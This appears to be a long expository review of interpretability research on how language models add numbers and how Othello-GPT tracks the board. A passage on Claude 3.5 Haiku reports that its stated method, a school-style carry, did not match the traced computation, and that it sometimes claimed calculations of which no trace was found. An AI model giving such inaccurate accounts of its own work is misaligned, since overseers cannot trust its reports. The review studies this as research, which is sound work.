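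According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the final position. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and the MLPs of layers 19 to 27 read the answer from it.

Patching experiments support this division of labour. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads achieved 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 mainly copy the helices for the two numbers, five write the helix for the sum to the output late in the model, and four do both. The MLP outputs in layers 14 to 18 increasingly resembled the helix for *a* + *b* and affected the logits mainly through later layers. From layer 19, the MLPs affected the logits more directly.

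They then examined the 4,587 neurons that mattered most, about 1% of the total. With every other neuron set to its average, GPT-J still got 80% of the prompts right. They modelled the input to each neuron as

*N*(*a*, *b*) = Σₜ [ *c*ₜ*t* + Σ_T *c*_{T,t} cos(2π(*t* − *d*_{T,t})/*T*) ],

where *t* stands in turn for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, *T* is one of the four periods, and the *c* and *d* are constants fitted to that neuron. This comes to 27 constants per neuron for 10,000 prompts. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with these fits, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. In layers 14 to 18, the fitted inputs depend mostly on *a* and *b* separately, and in later layers mostly on *a* + *b*.

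Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how the model combines the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*, which is the addition step itself. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities, but could not isolate the calculation, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in their small networks either. The identities require products such as cos(ω*a*) cos(ω*b*), and GPT-J's neurons do not multiply their inputs, so they would have to approximate these products. The evidence for the Clock in GPT-J is therefore good for the inputs and outputs of the addition, but indirect for the addition itself.

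Kantamneni and Tegmark also say the Clock may be only one method in an ensemble. The helix for *a* + *b* explained less of the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, even though the helix for *a* worked well in it. They think Llama's gated MLPs may have led it to learn modified or additional methods, and note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B look different from those in GPT-J.

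### The same sum for months, weekdays and hours

Questions about the calendar provide more direct evidence about Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found that the model answers "What month is six months after August?" by first calculating 6 + 8 = 14 in base ten and then converting 14 to February. Earlier research had found that the model represents months on a circle of twelve, so a Clock could instead answer the question by turning from August to February on that circle.

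They located the calculation by training a method to find small subspaces of the residual stream that carry a single quantity, such as the starting month. If a subspace carries the starting month, copying its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October. Just before the MLP of layer 18, such copying worked in 93–99% of cases for the starting point and the number of steps in all three calendar tasks. Just after it, copying the starting month mostly failed, but copying the result now worked. A probe did not reliably find the result on the circle for months, weekdays or hours until layers 22 to 25.

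The most informative experiments patched results from one task into another. Patching the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answered such questions correctly without the patch. In the other direction, patching "six months after August" into a plain addition led the model to answer 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching them into additions produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sums to a month. These patches into additions never raised the probability of a month's name.

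Some of the model's mistakes also fit this account. Llama 3.1 8B got every month right when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% right when it was larger. If the model were rotating around a circle of twelve months, going past December should be no harder. The model got "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, but patching its result into an addition problem gave the correct sum, 30. For the month questions it got wrong, 63% of such patches gave the right sum. The model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not try to explain.

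The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. The patching results fit best if the model counts Monday as 5, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

### Twenty-eight neurons in six clusters

To find the neurons that produce the sum, Feucht and colleagues looked for MLP neurons in layer 18 whose fixed vectors lie largely in the subspace for the result of an addition. They chose the cut-off by eye, and it left the 28 neurons described earlier (0.2% of the layer). These fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. As the sum increases, each neuron's activation rises and falls with the period of its cluster, and its fixed vector points along a Fourier feature with the same period.

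Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24% on plain addition and from 81% to 37% on questions about months. Keeping only these neurons in that layer's MLP left accuracy at 86% on addition and 78% on months. Reversing the sign of their activations reduced accuracy on addition to 3%. On a circle, reversing the sign moves a number to the opposite side, so the neurons should then promote wrong answers, which lowers accuracy more than setting them to zero.

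The remaining 24% is far above the 0.5% expected by chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answer. The experiment that kept only the 28 neurons also left the attention heads and all the other layers intact. Most of the added errors were on sums of two large numbers, and the researchers think they missed some neurons with long periods.

These neurons may also supply part of the step that was missing in GPT-J. Because Llama 3.1 8B has gated MLPs, a neuron can compute one reading from each number and multiply the two readings, as the identities require. In the task with hours, 17 of the 28 neurons did roughly this. For one of them, the first reading was high when the starting hour was a multiple of 5, and the second was high when the number of steps was one more than a multiple of 5. In plain additions, however, both readings of every neuron depended on both numbers,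 so the researchers could not match the neurons to the identities term by term.

### An illustration with 18 + 4

Feucht and colleagues show how these neurons respond to "four hours after 18:00", where the sum is 22. The calculation below is an illustration of how such a sum could select the answer, not a measurement of the model. It assumes that all six periods represent 22 perfectly and have equal weight. Each candidate *n* then scores

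*S*(*n*) = Σ cos(2π(*n* − 22)/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100.

| *n* | *T* = 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Total | Without *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3.27 | 2.27 |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 122 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

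With all six periods, 22 leads 23 by 2.94. Without period 2, the lead shrinks to 0.94, because the longer waves hardly change from one number to the next. Llama 3.1 8B has two neurons with period 2. Setting only these to zero in questions about months moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours of the wrong parity. In the illustration, parity doesn't help separate 22 from 24, since both are even, so the model needs periods 5 and 10 for that.

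Periods 50 and 100 separate 22 from 42, but in the model itself the neurons with those periods were almost inactive on this prompt. The other four periods would score 2 exactly as high as 22, and 02:00 is a possible answer, so something outside these neurons must help to exclude 2.

All six periods divide 100, so 122 ties with 22. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues patched "six months after August" into an addition, the probability of 114 rose as well as that of 14. They suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

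The same arithmetic fits GPT-J's mistakes. With only GPT-J's periods (2, 5, 10 and 100), the right answer scores 4, a number ten away scores 3.81, and an adjacent number scores only 1.12. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% were ten too low and 28% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry. They conclude that the errors arise when the model reads the answer from the helix. Errors of ten are also consistent with a bag of heuristics, because combining rules for last digits with rules for wide ranges would produce them too.

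Redundant circles may compensate for imprecise representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers. The fit was almost perfect, but adding numbers by adding their positions on the line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

*S*(*n*) scores candidates, but only as part of the final token scoring that every language model performs. The model computes the angles for 22, the sum of 18 and 4, before this scoring begins. The Clock algorithm never tries another candidate, such as 23, and checks it against 18 and 4.

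### Whether both accounts describe the same neurons

Suppose that, in an idealized model, a neuron's activation on a sum *s* is cos(2π(*s* − 8)/10), and its support for each number *n* is proportional to cos(2π(*n* − 8)/10). The neuron is most active on sums that end in 8 and gives the most support to numbers with the same last digit. The matching method of Nikankin and colleagues would therefore label it "the result ends in 8", with a perfect match. Taken alone, the neuron is a heuristic, because it does not distinguish 18 from 28 and also gives some support to 17 and 19.

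The label omits what happens on the other side of the circle. On sums that end in 3, the activation is −1, which reverses the neuron's effect, so the neuron now favours numbers that end in 3. Now add a second neuron that follows the sine of the same angle. By itself, it favours numbers whose last digit is 0 or 1 when the sum ends in 0 or 1. Together, the two neurons give each number *n* a score of

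cos(2π(*s* − 8)/10) cos(2π(*n* − 8)/10) + sin(2π(*s* − 8)/10) sin(2π(*n* − 8)/10) = cos(2π(*n* − *s*)/10).

This is the period-10 part of the score in the illustration, and it works for every last digit, including those that neither label covers. So a neuron that is a heuristic on its own can also be part of an organised sum across its cluster. Sorting neurons one at a time would miss this organisation, because it lies in how their outputs add up.

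Real clusters are less tidy, but Feucht and colleagues found that neurons with the same period work together. On the prompts they plotted, the output vectors of the six neurons with period 5 pointed in different directions, but their sum pointed roughly towards the correct remainder.

An algorithm can consist of many small contributions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the algorithm in small two-layer networks as a majority vote among neurons with different frequencies. In networks this small, researchers can check that the parts form a complete procedure. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, where some of the numbers were given as variables whose values it had to look up. The transformer used the same MLP for sums with and without variables, much as Llama 3.1 8B reuses its neurons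 for calculations with months. When they ran the MLP alone on every pair of numbers, it got 99.94% right. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have passed tests only with the rest of the model in place.

In both accounts, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the final position, where a small share of the MLP neurons compute the answer through their summed effects on the logits. Many of these neurons respond to remainders. Neither account explains how the model gets from the two numbers to their sum.

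Not all the rules fit the clusters, however. Two of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues described respond to multiples of 8 and of 13, and neither number is among the six periods. Fu and colleagues probed a transformer's number embeddings for remainders, and their probes did well for 2, 5 and 10 but stayed near chance for 3, 7 and 9. A purely base-ten Clock would not explain a neuron for multiples of 13. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 also fits poorly, since a neuron with period 100 that fired there would fire for results between 50 and 80 as well. A neuron could combine several periods to fire in only one range, but nobody has shown that this one does.

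The overlap is therefore probably partial. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that organised mechanisms and heuristics coexist in language models, and that researchers should ask which of them carries out a given task. For plain addition in Llama 3.1 8B, organised mechanisms seem to perform much of the computation. Feucht and colleagues could also use Fourier features to steer the model to a chosen sum, which would be unexpected if the model relied on a loose collection of rules. But they had to exaggerate the features tenfold, and steering still failed on some prompts, so other computations must also be affecting the answer.

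### Tests that would separate the accounts

The simplest way to distinguish range rules from periodic neurons would be to test larger numbers. A range rule applies to a single interval of sums, whereas a periodic neuron should become active again each time the sum increases by its period. The sums in both studies of periodic features went up to about 200, which allows only two cycles for a neuron with period 100. Llama 3.1 8B represents each whole number up to 999 as a single token, so researchers could follow the same neurons over ten cycles. GPT-J would be less suitable because its number representations change abruptly at 100.

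The predictions also differ for other operators. Subtraction is rotation in the opposite direction, so a Clock could use many of the same neurons for addition and subtraction. A bag of heuristics could also share neurons, but would not have to. Nikankin and colleagues found partial sharing, but this does not distinguish the two mechanisms because they did not sort the shared neurons by period.

Multiplication is harder to judge because neurons can look like a disorderly collection of rules until researchers find the right coordinates. Earlier studies of small networks that learned modular multiplication found a dense mixture of frequencies and no clear algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that these networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, the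 neurons form clean clusters by frequency. The same method would not work for ordinary multiplication, which has no prime modulus.

The tokenizer determines what the model has to calculate in one step. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and took up several tokens, every run developed clear features for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number fitted into one token, the features varied between runs and the probes stayed near chance. Fu and colleagues explain that a model writing a long sum three digits at a time must calculate each token modulo 1,000, which favours circular representations. In base 15, the models learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead. The periods therefore depend on the base and the format, and a Clock found in one model may not exist in another with a different tokenizer.

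Models that write one digit at a time also have to compute carries explicitly, whereas rotation on a circle with period 100 handles the carry from units to tens automatically. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models as they added three numbers of 10 or 12 digits, and found separate signals for the sum of a column and for the carry into it. This looks more like the column addition taught in school than like rotation, although the probes show only that the information is present, not that the models use it.

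*Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared two models by locating the directions that carry the result of a calculation, then intervening only on those that best matched Fourier features. This recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model that also processes images. Most of what determines the answer in Gemma4-12B-it must therefore lie outside the periodic features.

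## How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Studies of open models did not show how a model gets from the two numbers in a sum to the neurons that respond to their total. Ameisen and colleagues found a candidate for the missing step when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". In their attribution graph, one path estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. Both paths use features that act like entries in an addition table, and together the paths favour 95.

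### Two paths to 95

In this format, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign for each of these sums, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. On such a narrow task, the plot shows exactly when a feature is active, so researchers don't have to guess its role from text samples. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier misread one feature from text samples alone, taking it to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

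Lindsey and colleagues simplify the graph to roughly these steps:

| Step | Last-digit path | Size path |
|---|---|---|
| Describe each number | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Near 36; near 60 |
| Recognise the pair | Ends in 6 + ends in 9 | Near 36 + near 60 |
| Describe the sum | Ends in 5 | Near 92 |

The labels in the size path do not add up exactly because each marks the middle of a range. Ameisen and colleagues divide this path into a low-precision and a moderate-precision part. Near the end of the model, information about the sum's size and its last digit combines at features for sums that end in 95, which promote the answer.

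Neither path would be enough by itself. Knowing that the sum ends in 5 leaves twenty possibilities, from 5 to 195. The estimate leaves several numbers around 92, and 92 is wrong. But any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so together the paths give a single answer if the estimate is narrow enough. If it covered 88 to 97, for example, only 95 would remain.

The estimate also replaces the carry. With only the tens digits, the model would be adding a number in the thirties to one in the fifties, and the sum could be anything from 80 to 98, including both 85 and 95. The school method rules out 85 by carrying a 1 from 6 + 9, while the size path can rule it out by estimating both numbers more precisely. For example, if its features placed the first number between 34 and 38 and the second between 57 and 61, the sum would lie between 91 and 99, which excludes 85 without any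 carry.

### Why the last digit takes two steps

A feature for "the sum ends in 5" might seem simpler than a separate feature for each pair of digits. Ameisen and colleagues show why a network cannot build one directly from separate descriptions of the two numbers. A feature becomes active when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. For last digits *a* and *b*, its input minus the threshold has the form

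*p*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*) + *c*,

and the feature is active when *p* is positive. A general feature for sums ending in 5 would have to be active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. However,

*p*(6, 9) + *p*(7, 8) = *p*(6, 8) + *p*(7, 9),

because both sides contain the same terms. If both values on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, which end in 4 and 6.

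A feature for a single pair avoids the problem. For example, let *u*(6) and *v*(9) be 1, let *u* and *v* be 0 for all other digits, and let *c* be −1.5. Then *p* is 0.5 for 6 + 9 and negative for every other pair. A later feature can combine the features for the ten ordered pairs of digits whose sum ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs "lookup table features" and found that features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from those for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

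Some of this table may come from the tool, though, because the replacement model's features satisfy the constraint by construction, whatever the original model does. The review of circuit tracing on Neuronpedia warns that training such features preserves information but can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. Its example is addition, where attribution graphs show lookup tables but Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix. A model that added by rotation could therefore still look like a table of digit pairs in an attribution graph.

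Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as related, with their own features resembling high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock. But some important features respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, and Fourier features do not describe this response well. Raw neurons avoid the problem of the replacement model, but the digit neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* are evidence only for the last row of the table above, not for the digit pairs in the row before it.

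### Suppressing one path at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. They often needed interventions this strong to change an output, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 reduced activity along the whole last-digit path but left the features for "near 92" mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which is still in the nineties but ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. When the final 9 of 59 was suppressed instead, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic would give, since 6 + 6 is 12. The graph therefore predicts which part of the answer will go wrong, but not which digit will replace the correct one.

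Suppressing the size features of the two numbers instead weakened the features for the approximate sum, while the last-digit path continued to work. This is weaker evidence than a changed answer because, with attention patterns fixed, suppressing a feature almost has to weaken the features it feeds directly. Only effects further along the path, or on the output, really test the graph.

When the researchers also suppressed the feature group for 6 + 9, the model's answer spread over about five numbers. If that spread reflects the precision of the remaining size information, the last digit is enough to identify the answer, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. Suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread the answer more widely.

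### The same digit pair in citations and tables

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that isn't written as an addition problem. In one sample, a table of astronomical measurements, an observation period starts at minute 6. Earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number is likely to be 45. In another, monthly costs rise by $8,970 from $26,880, so the next one begins with 35.

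In one striking example, the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The citation contains neither 1959 nor a plus sign. In their graph for this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues recognised five features from the simple sums. These worked alongside features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

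Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, the features contribute the same arithmetic here as in a plain sum. This is better evidence of reuse than the features' activity alone, which might reflect only a resemblance between the texts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* showed such reuse in Llama 3.1 8B as well, using calendar questions. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

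Digit-pair features can also supply an intermediate result. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also feed later ones that lead to 27. Their effect therefore depends on the rest of the expression. A rule that only promoted 9 whenever 4 and 5 appeared would get this problem wrong.

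### How the model explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got 95. It replied with the school method, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But when they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same set of features for numbers, pairs and sums as in the bare prompt. The different wording of the two prompts therefore does not explain the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation.

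The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. But the graph shows no carry and no separate addition of the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, but had to learn to calculate without such a guide. Training on text rewards plausible explanations, and the usual explanation of 36 + 59 involves a carry. A model would probably give that explanation whichever method it used, so the explanation is little evidence of the method.

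A single exchange cannot show how often such mismatches occur. Anthropic also describes a case in which written reasoning matched the internal features. Asked for a calculation involving the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When the problem needed the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. A model's account of its method can suggest what to look for, but it is weak evidence about the mechanism until someone checks it. The same would apply to a model's statement that it had or had not compared several options.

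### A small bag of heuristics or a short algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues favour the view that the model uses "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program". Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the very last layers. Many also contribute their partial result directly to the output. For example, the pair 6 + 9 promotes every number ending in 5 without first being combined with the estimate. The range and last-digit rules in Llama 3 8B work the same way.

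But the features also build on one another, so Ameisen and colleagues replace the bag with a "Graph of Heuristics". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, similarly treat the two paths as complementary parts of one "coalitional computation" rather than separate circuits for addition, because each path supplies a constraint and only the combination gives 95.

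There is a reasonable case for calling this method an algorithm rather than a heuristic. The 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 involve only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, and a complete table of those pairs always gives the right last digit. Combined with an estimate that always narrows the sum to at most ten consecutive numbers, the table gives the right answer every time. The steps also have an order, since the model has to recognise a pair of last digits before it can describe the sum. Such a procedure would explain the model's perfect score on these sums, although a large enough set of overlapping rules could also achieve it.

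No one has yet shown that the features form this complete procedure. Neuronpedia compares an attribution graph to an "execution trace", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes *x* + *y*. Ameisen and colleagues made some progress towards a general account by examining the connections between features active across the 10,000 sums. Most of these connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. But the researchers deliberately did not measure whether the features in their simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the answer. Other rules may be correcting the two paths' mistakes, and ruling this out would require running the paths without the rest of the model's arithmetic features.

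The last-digit path would extend to larger numbers more easily than the size path. Its table works for numbers of any length, because only the last digits of the inputs affect the last digit of the sum. The size path has to become more precise as the range grows. Two numbers below 100 have 199 possible sums, so narrowing the answer to ten candidates means locating it within about a twentieth of the range. Two numbers below 1,000 have 1,999 possible sums, so ten candidates cover only about a two-hundredth of the range. The school method avoids this problem by repeating the same step for each column. The last-digit path is therefore a small but general algorithm if its table is complete, while the size path looks more like a set of heuristics that is accurate enough for small numbers.

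In the graph, both paths run from the two numbers towards the sum. The features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" narrow the answer, but no feature the researchers identified checks a candidate such as 85 against 36 and 59. This is fairly good evidence that the part of the calculation they could interpret involves no search, but it does not cover the error nodes or how the model's attention patterns are computed.

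## How Othello-GPT tracks the board

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input never includes the board, but its activations contain a record of the board that researchers can read and edit. In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that the network probably computes this record with many independent rules, each tied to a few squares. Othello suits this kind of study because a short program can compute the true board after every move. Researchers therefore know which intermediate result to look for, whereas in arithmetic they have to guess the intermediate steps.

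### Legal moves from lists of squares

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore affect squares far from the new disc, and the disc on a square can change colour many times in a game.

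In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5, without colours or any information about which squares are neighbours. The trained network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

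Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves, not to win. Because the moves in its training games are random, the best it can do is give every legal move the same probability. Working out where a move would lead does not improve its predictions.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, but probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Linear probes for this distinction were 99.6% accurate.

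Part of the board is easy to guess, however, so high accuracy alone can mislead. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier could predict each square from where and when the players had placed their discs, without working out any changes of colour. He compared this baseline with new probes on the original network:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Placement of discs only, without the network | 0.80–0.81 |
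| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 0.74 |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 0.89 |
| Linear probe for mine, theirs or empty | 0.99 |

The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which is strong evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for colours scores below the baseline, so it provides no evidence of this.

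To test whether the network uses this record, Li and colleagues edited its activations until their probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by just adding a probe's direction to the residual stream.

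Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked whether the network holds a second copy of the board. They removed the original probes' directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained new linear probes on the remainder. The new probes did no better than chance, so the network seems to have only one linear copy of the board at that point.

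In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. But according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a one-layer network encodes the board linearly, while only deeper networks use that encoding to predict moves.

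### A rule for one column

Empty squares are easy to identify because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy past moves to the current position. A probe applied right after these heads distinguished empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. Lin and colleagues traced one rule to neuron 421 in layer 1, counting layers from 0. The letters in Othello-GPT's notation mark rows, so A4 is on the top edge, with B4, C4 and D4 directly below it. The neuron fires when the last move was A4 and B4 and C4 are both occupied. It then shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

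For the player about to move, the new disc on A4 belongs to the opponent. If it trapped two or more discs in the column below, then B4, C4 and D4 all belong to the opponent too. The rule does not need to check that D4 is occupied, because the four central squares, including D4, are occupied from the start.

But the rule also ignores who owned the discs on B4 and C4. A4 may have been legal because it trapped discs along the top row, while B4 already belonged to the opponent and C4 to the player about to move. The move then traps nothing in the column, so C4 keeps its owner, but the neuron still pushes C4 towards "theirs". When the neuron fires wrongly, the network takes longer to settle on the right board, and later layers correct the mistake.

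Lin and colleagues inferred how neuron 421 affects the model's representation of the board by comparing the vector it writes with the directions of the linear probes. They also traced part of its input. When B4 is empty, neuron 377 in layer 0 suppresses neuron 421. If someone has already played B4, three attention heads suppress neuron 377, so neuron 421 can fire.

The probes also showed that the model's representation of individual squares swung back and forth through layers 0 to 4. Many fallible, conflicting rules would produce this pattern, but an algorithm that gradually refines a rough estimate might too.

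Lin and colleagues found many more rule-like neurons in the part of the network that selects legal moves. They listed 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each a line of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. They found 610 neurons that fire, almost without error, when any of a few such patterns for the same move is present. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75% of the patterns.

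Lin and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter by removing them and measuring the effect on the corresponding moves. Removing neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5% and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Removing neurons in the last layer raised the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 15%, so these neurons normally lower it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last-layer neurons help to even out the probabilities of the legal moves.

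They presented this work as an interim report. Their best guess was that the network had learned a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single compact algorithm.

### Later tests of the rules

Singh and colleagues, including two members of the original team, automated the search for rules. For each MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the true board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, whereas replacing them with their average activations sharply reduced its performance.

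Singh and colleagues then removed only the neurons whose trees respond to one particular pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes H3 legal. If the trees are right, H3 should lose probability when that diagonal makes it legal, but not when a different line does. Outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move fell below a tenth of its original probability in 34% of positions with the chosen pattern, compared with 8% of positions with a different one, so the neurons are fairly specific. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in most positions with the chosen pattern, and they infer that their analysis missed other mechanisms.

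The neurons that fit rules best are in layers 5 and 6, which select moves. Singh and colleagues describe the computation in layers 0 to 4, which compute the board, as more distributed. They also cite a 2025 investigation in which Jim Maar found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board and do not follow local rules. His finding casts doubt on the idea that single neurons update the board by following such rules. The evidence for local rules is good for legal moves but weaker for the board itself, where it relies heavily on examples such as neuron 421.

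Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of more than one mechanism. The network keeps a linear record of which discs the latest move captured. When they subtracted that record for one disc, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had kept its colour. From about halfway through the game, they could also sometimes read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than they could read the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few empty squares remain. Editing the network's internal representation of the board changed its predictions even late in the game, so the network was still using that representation.

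### What eight layers can compute

A person would follow the game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game because each update would need another layer. If it completed the board for move 20 in layer 5, only layer 6 or a later one could use that board at move 21, so the board for move 21 would be ready a layer later. Nanda and colleagues note that this procedure would require as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60.

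The network therefore has to compute many captures in parallel, using incomplete information about earlier boards. A sensible way to do this is to use rules that are usually right and that correct one another over a few layers. These rules may even be close to the best procedure that eight layers allow. If so, Othello-GPT is weak evidence that training favours heuristics over algorithms, because the network could not have implemented a step-by-step algorithm.

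Nobody has shown that the network's rules are optimal, though. Its 25 million parameters may have let it learn more rules than it needed, and Lin and colleagues think a smaller network might have to learn something more compact. The depth limit also does not account for every mistake. Even a 0.01% error rate is higher than a simple program for the game would have.

The rules may also add up to an algorithm, as the logic gates of an adding machine do. A program could find the legal moves by taking each square in turn, looking along all eight directions, and accepting any line of opposing discs that ends in one of the player's own. If separate neurons made all these checks at once, they would look like a long list of local rules. Counting every combination of square, direction and length that fits on the board gives exactly 1,036, the number of patterns that Lin and colleagues listed. (That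 count includes 76 patterns for the central squares, where nobody can play, so the neurons probably cover slightly more than 75% of the usable ones.)

A complete and accurate set of such detectors would be an algorithm, and the network's method for legal moves may come close to one. Neuron 421 is more like a heuristic. Its rule is wrong on some boards, and Lin and colleagues found that it does not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, although one would expect a general procedure for captures to do so.

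### A world model without search

In this research, a world model is an internal representation of the process that produces the data, which here means the state of the board. Othello-GPT's representation of the board serves as a world model for predicting legal moves, but it may not be useful for much else.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Othello and tested whether they relied on the board when learning a new task. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a small sample of games. A network that relied on the board should then make the same prediction for any two games that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.70, no better than a transformer with no Othello training, which scored 0.71.

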